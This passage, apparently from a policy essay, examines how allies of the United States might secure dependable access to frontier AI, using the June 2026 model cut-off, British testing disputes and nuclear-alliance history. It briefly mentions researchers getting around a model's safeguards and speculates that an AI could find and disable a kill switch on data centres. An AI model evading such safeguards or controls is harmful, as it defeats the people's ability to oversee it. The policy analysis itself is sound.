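China has made its own offer by setting up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Mao presented as a way to make AI technology and services more accessible, especially to the Global South. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reports that representatives of 37 countries attended a training workshop in Beijing in September. This helps countries use AI, which would be valuable if good models were cheap, but it doesn't protect them against a state that has much better models.

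### The UAE's deal

The UAE is the first international partner in Stargate, the American programme of very large AI data centres that OpenAI helped to launch. According to Chatham House, the UAE gave up the aim of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and massive investment in infrastructure. It had capital, energy and a useful location to bargain with. Chatham House concludes that the UAE depends on American technology but is "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

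On that account, the UAE has obtained the first two items on the list, models and compute, in a more concrete form than any Pax Silica text offers. The compute may prove more durable, because a government can end access to a model in an evening, while a data centre on Emirati soil would remain there. If the United States withdrew its models, the UAE might still run open-weight ones at the site, provided it controlled the site and could keep the chips working. It would still depend on American suppliers for the next generation of chips.

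The UAE's case also shows how quickly American terms change. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI compute. The Atlantic Council reports that the UAE, India and Singapore, all in the second tier, objected to the idea of staying at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration then withdrew the framework and made the UAE a showcase partner. A later president could reverse that gain. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that the superpower will remain "both willing and able" to provide access.

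Partners also have to adapt to the patron's rules. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced an assurance framework designed to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The Gulf is a dangerous place for a data centre. The National reports that the Iran war halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks, so any pact that relies on compute there also needs ordinary air and naval defence.

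### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to a select group of users earlier in 2026, because it was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Foreign governments badly wanted it for the same reason. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. Allies then gained wider access through Project Glasswing, a programme that shares the model for cyber defence.

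On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with the same underlying capabilities. Fable had more safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was mostly for vetted organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees (Martin 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Until then, American export controls had mainly targeted chips and other hardware.

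The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, which officials feared hackers would use to find and exploit software flaws. It was not a response to any ally's conduct. Anthropic replied that its tests of the method had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model from any company.

The Pax Silica summit took place while the ban was in force. When The National asked about the restrictions, a State Department representative said that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and the coalition is "built exactly on that understanding". That is a fair reading of the declaration, so the ban broke no promise to the other members.

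Washington relaxed the ban in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that in the last full week of June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. It restored Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the government had approved, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). Foreign institutions that had hoped to use Mythos 5 were still shut out, so Bove's statement that this brought back the situation from before the ban is true only for Fable users.

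The ban did little immediate damage. It lasted 18 days, Americans also lost access for most of that time, and other companies' models stayed online. Even a permanent ban would leave allies with open-weight models. Relying on those would be tolerable for a bank that wants help with paperwork, but it could be disastrous for a ministry defending a power grid against attackers with better models.

The precedent is more worrying than the damage, because the government acted within days of the release, apparently without consulting allies, and made no exception for them. The government also had other ways to control access. In late June, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. An executive order Trump signed that month set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give federal officials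 up to 30 days to examine the most advanced models before release. The three Pax Silica texts give allied governments no comparable chance to object.

By early July European allies were demanding access to Mythos while building defence AI of their own. Stanciuc says Washington "whipsawed" between export controls and wider access for allies. NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, but Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely cover the issue.

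### The dispute over British testing

Britain's case shows most clearly what happened to allied access after July. Its AI Security Institute tests unreleased American models for dangerous capabilities, and in July the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of China's Kimi K3. If close cooperation could secure access for anyone, it should have done so for the institute's officials.

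In September the White House ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the White House had reversed the decision after private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the reports from The Telegraph and The Guardian. Britain apparently needed American permission even to test models from DeepMind, which is based in Britain.

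Britain had been a member of Pax Silica throughout, but its membership did not prevent the block, and nothing in the reports suggests that it helped to end it. A minister's good contacts helped to end the block, but relying on such contacts would be a poor model for countries with less to offer or a worse relationship with the president.

The block also made it somewhat more likely that a flaw in a new model would go undetected, because it removed outside testers for several weeks, and they can catch problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to report. The United States had its own testers, but they answer to the government that was arguing for lighter regulation. Butcher notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants common international safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

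Governments can also seek commitments directly from companies. On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The US government did not sign. Under the declaration, developers will disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will also maintain ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use.

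This is closer to what a country worried about accidents needs than anything in Pax Silica, but it also has no penalties. And the companies could not keep a promise of testing access if Washington ordered them to break it, as Anthropic showed in September when it restricted the British testers' access.

### If the best models stay inside the labs

So far, an ally has lost access when the US government intervened. Companies might also stop offering their best models. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

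If the labs withheld their best models from the public, the promises in Pax Silica would lose most of their value without anyone breaking them. The signatories promise to try to give trusted partners access to technology, and they could point out that American customers had no access either. Allies would see only the weaker public models and might not know how far behind they were. The right to test unreleased models would become much more valuable, because it would let a foreign government see at least part of what the labs had.

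A better pact for that situation would promise security fixes instead of access to models. An American agency or company could run its strongest model on an ally's networks, find the flaws and supply the repairs, while keeping the model under American control. But the ally would have to open its most sensitive systems to the United States, whose agencies, Stanciuc reports, have been testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as for defence. A government would need to trust the United States a good deal to accept this, and it would have to accept it again every time the model improved.

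### Supply chains, access or sovereignty

The June ban provides a rough test of whether membership of Pax Silica protects access, because it applied to both members and non-members. Citizens of Japan, South Korea and the UAE, which had signed the declaration, lost and regained Fable 5 on the same days as citizens of Canada, which had not. The first release of Mythos 5 was limited to organisations in the United States. If the declaration had any influence on the decision, members should have received an exemption, some warning or an earlier return of access. Defenders of Pax Silica could reply that it was barely six months old and was never meant to govern access to models. The second point is largely right, so a government should not treat Pax Silica as a security pact.

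If members follow through, these texts protect supply chains. Shared definitions of sensitive technology make it easier to coordinate export controls, and more sources of minerals and chips would reduce the harm if China cut off supplies. Allies benefit, but the United States benefits most because it turns the chips into frontier models, and secure supplies help it keep its lead over China.

Guarding ports and chip factories in ten countries will not protect the American lead if a spy can copy a model from a company's servers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, told The Guardian that AI companies do not have the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

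Sovereignty is harder to judge because the two sides use the word differently. According to Brussels Report (2026), Helberg promotes "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to the "digital sovereignty" of the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which he argues would lead countries to duplicate each other's investments. Washington would see a second frontier lab in Europe or Asia as a prime example of such duplication. The country building the lab would want the duplication, because the lab could serve as a backup only if it did the same work as the American ones. A government that takes Helberg's advice saves the cost of a lab, but if Washington repeats the June order and keeps it in place, that government will have no frontier model of its own to fall back on.

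## What could make the leading power keep its promises

None of the American AI agreements penalises a breach, so an ally that wants the promises in them to last has to impose a penalty itself. Allies hand over chips, machines and diplomatic support while the leading power is still developing its AI, but most of what they want in return, above all protection, comes later, when that power has much better AI and needs them much less. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a binding promise today, but one of them will want to break it later and has no way to bind itself now. It can arise without bad faith, since a president who means to share may have a successor who doesn't.

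### A bargain in two periods

In each period of an imaginary deal between a patron and an ally, the ally can supply chip-making equipment and factory capacity, and the patron can share its best AI. If the patron refuses to share, the ally withholds its support for that period and neither gets anything from the deal.

In period one, the ally's support is worth 10 to the patron. The patron loses 4 by sharing, counting the security risk and the loss of an exclusive advantage. By period two, the patron's AI can design and run replacements for most of what the ally supplied, so the support is worth only 2. The patron would now lose 12 by sharing, because sole possession of the best AI has become far more valuable.

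| | Value of the ally's support | Cost of sharing | Patron's payoff if it keeps the deal | Patron's payoff if it breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period one | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Period two | 2 | 12 | −10 | 0 |

The patron keeps its word in period one and breaks it in period two. To prevent that, the ally must threaten a penalty greater than 10. If the patron thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the ally would follow through, the penalty has to exceed 40. If the cost of sharing had stayed at 4, a penalty of just over 2 would have been enough, provided it was certain to be imposed. AI progress therefore raises the penalty an ally needs while weakening its means of imposing one.

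An ally that foresees all this may still sign, because a few years of access are valuable. But if its support helps the patron reach period two sooner, the ally will also run out of things to bargain with sooner. The patron's reputation doesn't solve the problem either. Betraying one ally would frighten the others, but that deters the patron only while it still needs them.

The example also assumes that the patron considers what it would lose by breaking its promise. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that the current US administration does. He argues that officials never seriously considered the effects on allies when they cut off foreign users in June 2026, and concludes that "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration".

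### The Vassal's Wager

A country that joins a superpower but can't enforce the superpower's promises is making the Vassal's Wager. It hopes that its patron will win the AI race, keep control of its AI, avoid a devastating war and then leave the country alone.

Enforcement can improve only the last of these chances, that the patron behaves well. If all four start at 80 per cent, raising the last to 100 lifts the ally's total chance of safety from 41 to 51 per cent. If the ally instead gives its patron only a 30 per cent chance of behaving well, perfect enforcement lifts the total from 15 to 51 per cent. A government that trusts Washington should therefore worry more about accidents and war than about the wording of its deal.

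Allies have some reason to trust the United States. A country that could become as rich as it liked might gain little from mistreating Canada or Japan, and Forethought thinks that controlling other nations is not an important American goal. But Small Wars Journal (2026) observes that the United States has increasingly used its economic and security leverage to extract concessions from partners. According to Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica*, Washington reportedly stopped delivering on the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal in December 2025 because it wanted concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy issues, including food safety standards. Washington did this while it still needed allied supply chains, so allies have little reason to expect more restraint once it no longer needs them.

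### Two plans for keeping leverage

Forethought proposes a plan in two stages. In the first, the middle powers keep as much economic and military power as they can while AI improves rapidly. They insist on access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on comparable access for their armed forces, and they have a credible alternative if Washington refuses. They also build factories, robots and batteries, which powerful AI makes more valuable. In the second stage, they use this power to make sure that superintelligence will refuse to help the United States or China crush them. Success at either stage would be enough, but Forethought wants countries to pursue both from the start because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

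Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* relies on trade instead. It treats AI as a force multiplier that makes an existing economy and army more productive, so the leader gains more from AI if it has a larger economy and army to start with. If China has twice America's industrial capacity, American AI must raise output by twice as large a factor as Chinese AI for America to draw level. If allies add 60 per cent to America's capacity, the factor need only be 1.25 times as large. Countries such as Germany and Japan could offer AI-ready factories in exchange for models, compute and protection.

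Such an alliance would be more conditional than one based on shared values, but Leicht expects it to survive changes of government better, as long as the allies keep producing something America wants. The two-period example shows what happens when they stop. Leicht accepts that the terms will get worse as AI improves and urges countries to bargain early. The introduction to his interview on the podcast High Variance says there are perhaps a few years left to act.

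### Chip-making equipment and other chokepoints

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Every leading-edge processor for Apple, Nvidia and AMD depends on its equipment at some stage, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. If Washington cut Europe off from frontier AI, the Dutch government could stop ASML from exporting new machines and servicing installed ones, including those in American factories. Dubach, in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, points out that this possibility makes a cut-off less likely but would not reduce the damage if one happened.

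An embargo would work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running and chip factories could keep using their machines until they needed parts or repairs. If the United States had enough chips for two more years of development and expected a decisive lead within one, the embargo would come too late. Chokepoint leverage therefore runs out some time before superintelligence arrives, and sooner if the leader has stockpiled more chips.

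The leading power can also replace its suppliers. Washington wants to rebuild at home many of the industries it asks allies to contribute. Leicht warns that if ASML cooperated so closely that Americans could make its machines themselves, the Netherlands would give up its advantage. Allies that expect to be replaced will hesitate to expand production for the United States. Reed (2026), summarising an interview with Leicht, lists among the plan's weaknesses the American incentive to re-industrialise and cut partners out.

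The Dutch government does not fully control its own chokepoint either. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, and American export rules apply to some chip-making equipment made abroad. A ban would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories depend on the machines and whose support Europe would want. Blackman reports in *ASML's warning for Europe* that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that no region controls enough of the supply chain to direct outcomes through chip allocation alone. Fouquet has a commercial interest in selling machines rather than having governments use them as leverage, but his description of the supply chain is right.

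Most countries have no ASML, and they can't create one quickly. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy trace Taiwan's strength in semiconductors to investments in the early 1980s, so a country that started today could easily miss the period in which chokepoints matter. It might do better to join others. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, suggests that middle powers pool their chokepoints and negotiate for access together, which would risk far less money than building a frontier lab. (Other proposals would use a coalition's trade sanctions to stop the leader instead of bargaining with it.)

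A joint threat is stronger only if the countries making it stay united. When discussing a joint lab, Leicht imagines Washington offering one close ally, such as Britain, huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. The same offer could break up a bargaining coalition, because each member would fear that another was about to accept and so have a reason to accept first.

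### Data centres on allied soil

Countries without a chokepoint may still have land, electricity and a government that can approve buildings quickly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Leicht recommends trading these for access to AI models. AI companies need more compute to run their models for customers. A country could offer a data centre of about a gigawatt within one to two years, and in return the company would guarantee in writing that the country's market gets the same models as the American one.

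The company would then have its own interest in defending the deal. If Washington proposed to restrict exports, Anthropic and its chip supplier Nvidia would lobby for an exemption because they would have contracts to honour and a large investment abroad to protect. Leicht thinks such exemptions are not hard to get if someone involved in the discussions has a reason to ask for one. He also prefers deals with companies because Washington can reopen a deal between governments over an unrelated dispute.

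The host country's leverage depends on how much the company needs the data centre. Leicht estimates that one major American lab has scheduled roughly five to six gigawatts of computing capacity. Losing one gigawatt would therefore remove between a sixth and a fifth of that capacity, which would be serious but survivable. The leverage lasts only while compute is scarce, so it would fade if the United States built enough at home or if better algorithms reduced the need for chips. Companies may also withdraw before then, as OpenAI did from its part of the British programme, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

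Commercial parity would not have protected an ally from the June order. Leicht argued in the interview, while Fable 5 was offline everywhere, that the shutdown was compatible with parity because no market had the model. The outcome was compatible, but the order itself barred only foreigners. A company able to separate its users by nationality would have kept serving Americans and cut off an ally that had built it a data centre.

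Access for military and intelligence uses is even harder to guarantee. Reed, the interviewer, objected that the labs would be powerless if the government decided to withdraw access. Leicht replied that compute matters less in these cases than cooperation on security. Foreign firms and agencies would have to meet standards that Washington would probably set, including on their ties to China. Allies could earn access by meeting these standards, but Washington could decide whether they had met them.

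### Shares in the labs

Forethought suggests that middle powers could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in the leading AI companies once those companies go public, in return for guaranteed access. They would have to negotiate that guarantee when buying new shares directly from the company. Buying existing shares on an exchange brings dividends and votes but no right to use the product on special terms, and the company receives no money from the sale.

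This kind of leverage lasts only while a company needs outside capital and can still decide whom to serve. Frontier labs now need a great deal of capital, but they can raise much of it in the United States. The US government can also block foreign stakes on national-security grounds or forbid the company to honour the guarantee. Leicht expects the government to take shares of its own and tie the labs closely to its intelligence agencies, which would leave a foreign minority owner with little say.

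Shares are more useful as compensation. A country that owned 5 per cent of a lab would receive 5 per cent of any dividends, even if its citizens could not use the best models. The money would not defend a power grid, but it might pay for hospitals if the country's industries were losing business to American AI. The shares would be worth most if the lab became immensely profitable, which is roughly when the country would need the money. A hostile patron could still seize the shares or tax them heavily.

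Attracting an entire lab would give a country more control than owning part of one, but Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, considers such a move unrealistic. He describes frontier developers as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute", and no group of Western democracies could offer Anthropic anything like the compute it has coming online in the United States.

### A turn to China

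Forethought's plan depends on China, because allies that could get frontier AI only from the United States would have to accept American terms. If the United States denied them access and China offered it, they would send their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is politically far-fetched today, but considers it the allies' only real alternative to begging the United States for access.

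The threat is powerful in a close race because the patron would lose the equipment and its rival would gain it. Suppose that in the two-period example the patron would lose 4 from an embargo alone, well short of the 10 needed to keep it in the deal. If the same equipment went to its main rival, the loss might be 15, which is enough if the patron is sure the ally would follow through. If the patron thinks the chance of that is only one in four, its expected loss is less than 4 and the patron breaks the deal.

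Washington has good reasons to doubt the threat to turn to China. The Netherlands already bans the export of ASML's most advanced machines to China, and Europe has to keep the American chips it buys from reaching China, as IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026) describes. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe also depend on American forces. A government that turned to China would risk losing its army's supplies as well as its AI. Even preparing to turn is risky, because the Chinese ties that make the threat credible could disqualify a country from the secure access that Leicht describes.

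China would also have to be willing to supply what the ally needs. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already released as open source is exempt, and the commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

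Under the draft rules, an ally could still use China's closed models over the internet or download its open-weight ones. But Beijing could cut off the closed models as easily as Washington cut off Fable 5. The nearest substitute for the American access the ally had lost would be to run China's best closed models in its own data centres, and Beijing might refuse to license those models. The rules aren't final and may turn out to be mild, but they show that China is preparing to control its best AI as the United States does. An ally that changed sides could therefore face the same commitment problem again, with a patron whose models are about seven months behind America's.

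Downloading open-weight models partly avoids this problem. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes cheap, near-frontier open-weight models as central to China's strategy. But it also says that China has a chokehold on critical raw materials and on components such as magnets and batteries, which industrial robot makers need. A European country that relied on Chinese AI as well as Chinese magnets would be more exposed to pressure from Beijing than it is now.

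A threat to turn to China works only while Chinese help could still change the outcome, and it is probably strongest when the race is closest. Carrying it out then would make the race even closer, because it would move supplies from the leader to the follower.

### Switches on American data centres

A chip embargo would take effect slowly, and a threat to turn to China is hard to believe. An agreed means of disabling data centres would at least work faster. Forethought describes one version, which it credits to the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI. The allies keep supplying chips, the United States keeps supplying frontier AI, and the allies have a way to destroy American data centres if the United States stops sharing its AI. Forethought also mentions putting data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

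The penalty could be large enough to work even if the patron doubts that the ally would use it. If losing the data centres reduced the patron's payoff by 60 in the two-period example, a one-in-four chance of losing them would mean an expected loss of 15, more than the 10 it gains by breaking the deal. The ally could also impose the penalty immediately, however many chips the patron had stockpiled.

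It is hard to imagine an American government accepting this, because its most important industry would be at the mercy of foreign leaders and of any hacker who broke into their systems. The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as a breach. The June order would have counted on its first day, although it was a clumsy response to a security problem and lasted 18 days. A one-month grace period would keep the switch from being triggered by an order like that, but it would also give a patron that intended to break the deal a month to disarm the switch.

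Allies might not dare to use the switch either, because destroying data centres on American soil to protect their access to software would be close to an act of war against a nuclear power. The arrangement would stop working once the United States had built enough hidden compute, or once its AI could find and disable the switch. Forethought itself treats the idea as one for much later, when governments fully grasp what superintelligence would mean.

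### AI that refuses to attack partners

None of the methods described so far would work if the leader became strong enough to ignore retaliation. The second stage of Forethought's plan, a superintelligence that refuses any order to attack other countries, is meant to work even then. Once such a system was in place, the allies would no longer need leverage. In a variant of the plan, the AI would also guarantee them equal access to later models, which would protect their relative wealth as well as their independence.

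A binding promise would require the United States to give up control of its most powerful technology for good. That is a bigger concession than it might look, even though the country could still grow as rich as it liked and defend itself. In return, other countries would trade with it, leave its data centres alone and stop threatening nuclear war.

Such a promise would be hard to verify. Inspectors could conceivably check how a company trained a model, but they would also have to establish that Americans had no other AI, army or legal power capable of overcoming that model. Forethought compares this to predicting "who would win this civil war". Even if inspectors confirmed that one system refused to attack Denmark, they would still have to rule out a second system elsewhere that would attack.

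The wording of the rule would matter too. An order to bomb a neighbour is clearly an attack, but it is less clear whether the AI should help an American company buy most of a neighbour's farmland, or help Washington block its imports. A narrow rule would leave the leader free to dominate economically, while a broad one would let an AI overrule an elected government on ordinary trade policy.

Forethought expects this to happen gradually, if at all, as governments hand more and more control to systems of this kind until humans can no longer take it back. It recommends that allies begin with modest demands. They could ask to see the documents that set out how the US government's AI systems should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. The United States could accept these demands without giving up control, so it could later change its mind.

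### Leverage or vassalage

Leicht's essay *Alliance Engine* extends the bargain to manufacturing. As Caffarra, a competition economist, summarises it, American labs would supply the models and European manufacturers their data and expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures with subsidies and looser rules on industrial data. The labs would keep to the bargain because they want places to build data centres and a share of industrial growth, and because neither side could take over an integrated business alone. By Caffarra's account, Leicht now concedes that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy" in itself, so the leverage has to come from manufacturing.

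Caffarra's October essay calls this arrangement vassalage. Leicht treats the division of profits as a matter for contracts, but Caffarra thinks that whoever controls the combined system will take most of the profits whatever the contract says, and that the arrangement would only move Europe's dependency from cloud computing to manufacturing.

*‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do without the other. A manufacturer that has built its operations around one company's model and infrastructure has no alternative left, and the model will also have taken in its processes, trade secrets, prices and contracts. Long-term agreements are almost never enforceable once circumstances change. European firms already had this problem with app stores, which were supposed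 to treat developers fairly because stores need apps. But there were two stores and about two million apps, so a single developer had little bargaining power.

That precedent is the best part of Caffarra's case, because it shows that two sides can need each other and still have very unequal leverage. If a lab serves 200 manufacturers of similar size, it loses half a per cent of that business when one leaves or is cut off, while the manufacturer may have to stop production. The same imbalance weakens Forethought's advice to adopt American AI widely so that the labs would lose too much by cutting countries off. Adoption makes a break more damaging for both sides, and usually more so for the customer.

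The case against Caffarra is that customers can benefit from technology they don't control. Forethought notes that the makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value, and that competition between labs may drive down prices. Much of the gain would then go to the owners of factories, brands and expertise, most of which are outside the United States. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* points out that Google made a fortune in Europe while Europeans enjoyed Search, Maps and Gmail. It also argues that Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing, while Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports.

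These replies are convincing where customers can change suppliers. A manufacturer could keep its data on its own servers, use models from two labs and have an open-weight model ready as a substitute. It would lose some of the efficiency expected from deep integration, but it would keep the alternatives that Caffarra says it needs. Governments following Leicht's plan could make these precautions a condition of their subsidies.

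Having two American suppliers would not help if Washington barred both from serving foreigners. Leicht conceded in June that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI", though he still considered leverage the best first choice. Caffarra wants Europe to build its own stack, the computing infrastructure and software that its industry runs on. European factories could then switch to it if an American supplier raised its prices or shut them out, but it would not protect their governments from a patron whose best models were far ahead of anything the stack could run.

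## What nuclear alliances show about joining and building

After 1945, America's allies faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. They could rely on American bombs for protection or build their own. In *Atomic Assurance*, a study of how alliances affect the spread of nuclear weapons, Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty states that at least considered getting the bomb, more than half of them aligned with the United States. Britain is the most useful example because it joined an American programme, lost its place, built a bomb alone and then got back in.

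### How Britain joined, built and rejoined

Britain already had an atomic project when Churchill and Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They agreed to pool their countries' work, never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against anyone else only if both governments consented. They justified pooling by calling duplicate plants "an improvident use of war resources". Helberg makes a similar case against duplicate AI investments today. Because most of the spending would be American, Churchill let the US president decide what share of any commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

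In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill promised that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan unless both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and nobody in Washington could find the American copy of the promise. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked the British for a photocopy, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's published text.

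President Truman signed a new memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers in November 1945, calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memo from the 1950s, Britain then announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. Truman replied that the 1945 memorandum covered only basic scientific information. American officials also hesitated to help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. So Britain's decision to build at first made the Americans less willing to share.

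In July 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which made sharing atomic bomb secrets with other countries punishable by death or life imprisonment. The arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, had hardened opinion during the debate. The American and British governments had kept the Quebec Agreement secret, so most members of Congress voted without knowing about it.

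Britain had some leverage because it and the United States were splitting new uranium ore equally. British stocks grew far beyond current needs while the American programme ran short, so Washington resumed negotiations in late 1947. Under the deal of January 1948, the United States got most of the available ore, while Britain ran down its stocks and gave up its say over the use of the bomb. Britain got very little for its best source of leverage, only exchanges of information in nine agreed areas, which Arneson admits the Americans kept narrower than the British wanted.

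In 1949 the United States offered to make bombs available to Britain if it curtailed its own programme. Accepting would have given Britain nuclear weapons years sooner, but it refused because depending on American bombs was not "compatible with our status as a first-class power". Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. Four weeks later the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen device, and the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy saw little to gain from sharing with a country that was still years behind.

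The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Three weeks later Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met in Washington and agreed to study closer nuclear cooperation. On 8 November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress relaxed the law the following summer, and in July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange classified information about weapon design.

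### Whether building bought Britain its way back in

The best evidence that it did is the 1958 amendment, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*. It allows the president to supply non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons, or nuclear material for making them, only to a country that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Only Britain qualified in 1958, and it might not have if it had accepted the American offer of 1949.

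The programme also gave Britain something to trade. When the two countries' weapon designers met in August 1958, the Americans disclosed nine designs and the British disclosed seven, some of which impressed the Americans. The British scientist John Corner estimated that Britain gained two years of knowledge from these exchanges.

But building a bomb was not enough. Britain's 1952 test changed little, and the talks of October 1957 began two weeks before its successful hydrogen bomb test. Sputnik gave Washington a reason to want help, Eisenhower already disliked the McMahon Act, and both governments wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956. Congress may also have chosen the condition to admit Britain and exclude everyone else. The law requires the recipient to contribute materially to "the mutual defense and security", so a country that built a bomb but stayed out of any alliance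 would not have qualified. Britain regained access to American nuclear cooperation because it was both an ally and a builder, and doing so took twelve years.

Phillips argues more generally in *Securing guarantees* that nuclear proliferation can strengthen great powers' commitments. Washington's commitment to Britain was stronger after 1958, but Britain also became dependent on the United States in a new way. British designers adapted an American warhead, which cut the cost of one type of bomb from £1.2 million to £500,000. Britain then staked its deterrent on Skybolt, an American missile, and faced a crisis when the Kennedy administration moved to cancel it. Washington sold Britain Polaris missiles instead. Nixon later halted nuclear cooperation again. Lanoszka calls Britain a "partially subordinated" nuclear ally, although it could still destroy Moscow without American permission.

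### France's independent force

France built its bomb without that dependence. De Gaulle asked Eisenhower in 1959 whether future presidents would risk the destruction of American cities to keep Paris free. France tested a bomb in February 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966.

Lanoszka thinks Washington could not stop France from building the bomb because it had little to threaten France with. The French economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's between 1950 and 1973, and by 1965 France was rich enough to put pressure on the dollar by converting its surpluses into gold. By the late 1960s the Americans were seeking French cooperation on nuclear weapons. But Badalassi and Gloriant, who compare French and West German strategy, call the idea that the bomb had fully restored French independence "partially illusory". France remained in NATO, and American troops in West Germany still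 stood between France and the Soviet army.

### The allies that Washington restrained

West Germany wanted a bomb even though it had a defence treaty and hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons. In 1956 rumours spread that Washington would cut the US Army by a third, and soon afterwards West Germany joined a short-lived nuclear project with France and Italy.

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) uses West Germany's history from 1954 to 1969 to argue that a patron may have to threaten an ally with abandonment, as well as protect it, to keep it from building nuclear weapons. *Article Review 50* (Miller 2016) explains that such threats work only if the patron promises to keep protecting the ally if it complies, and the ally depends heavily on the patron's forces. Miller finds the German evidence convincing, but Lanoszka considers the role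 of American threats overstated and gives more weight to domestic politics and prestige.

South Korea started its nuclear weapons programme after Nixon unexpectedly announced the withdrawal of an American division. Between 1974 and 1976, Washington used South Korea's dependence on American money and technology to suppress the programme, and pressed Seoul into ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. Fears of a Korean bomb returned when Jimmy Carter then proposed withdrawing all remaining American ground troops. South Korea was still violating international safeguards in the early 1980s.

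Taiwan began its programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. Lanoszka describes how, over two decades, American intelligence kept finding work that Taiwan had promised not to do, including a secret uranium enrichment programme in 1978. Washington eventually forced Taiwan to close its main reactor by threatening to stop shipments of the heavy water it needed. By then Taiwan had lost its American defence treaty, which ended in 1979 as Washington moved closer to Beijing, even though Taiwan had given in to American demands in the late 1970s.

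### Whether guarantees reduce the demand for nuclear weapons

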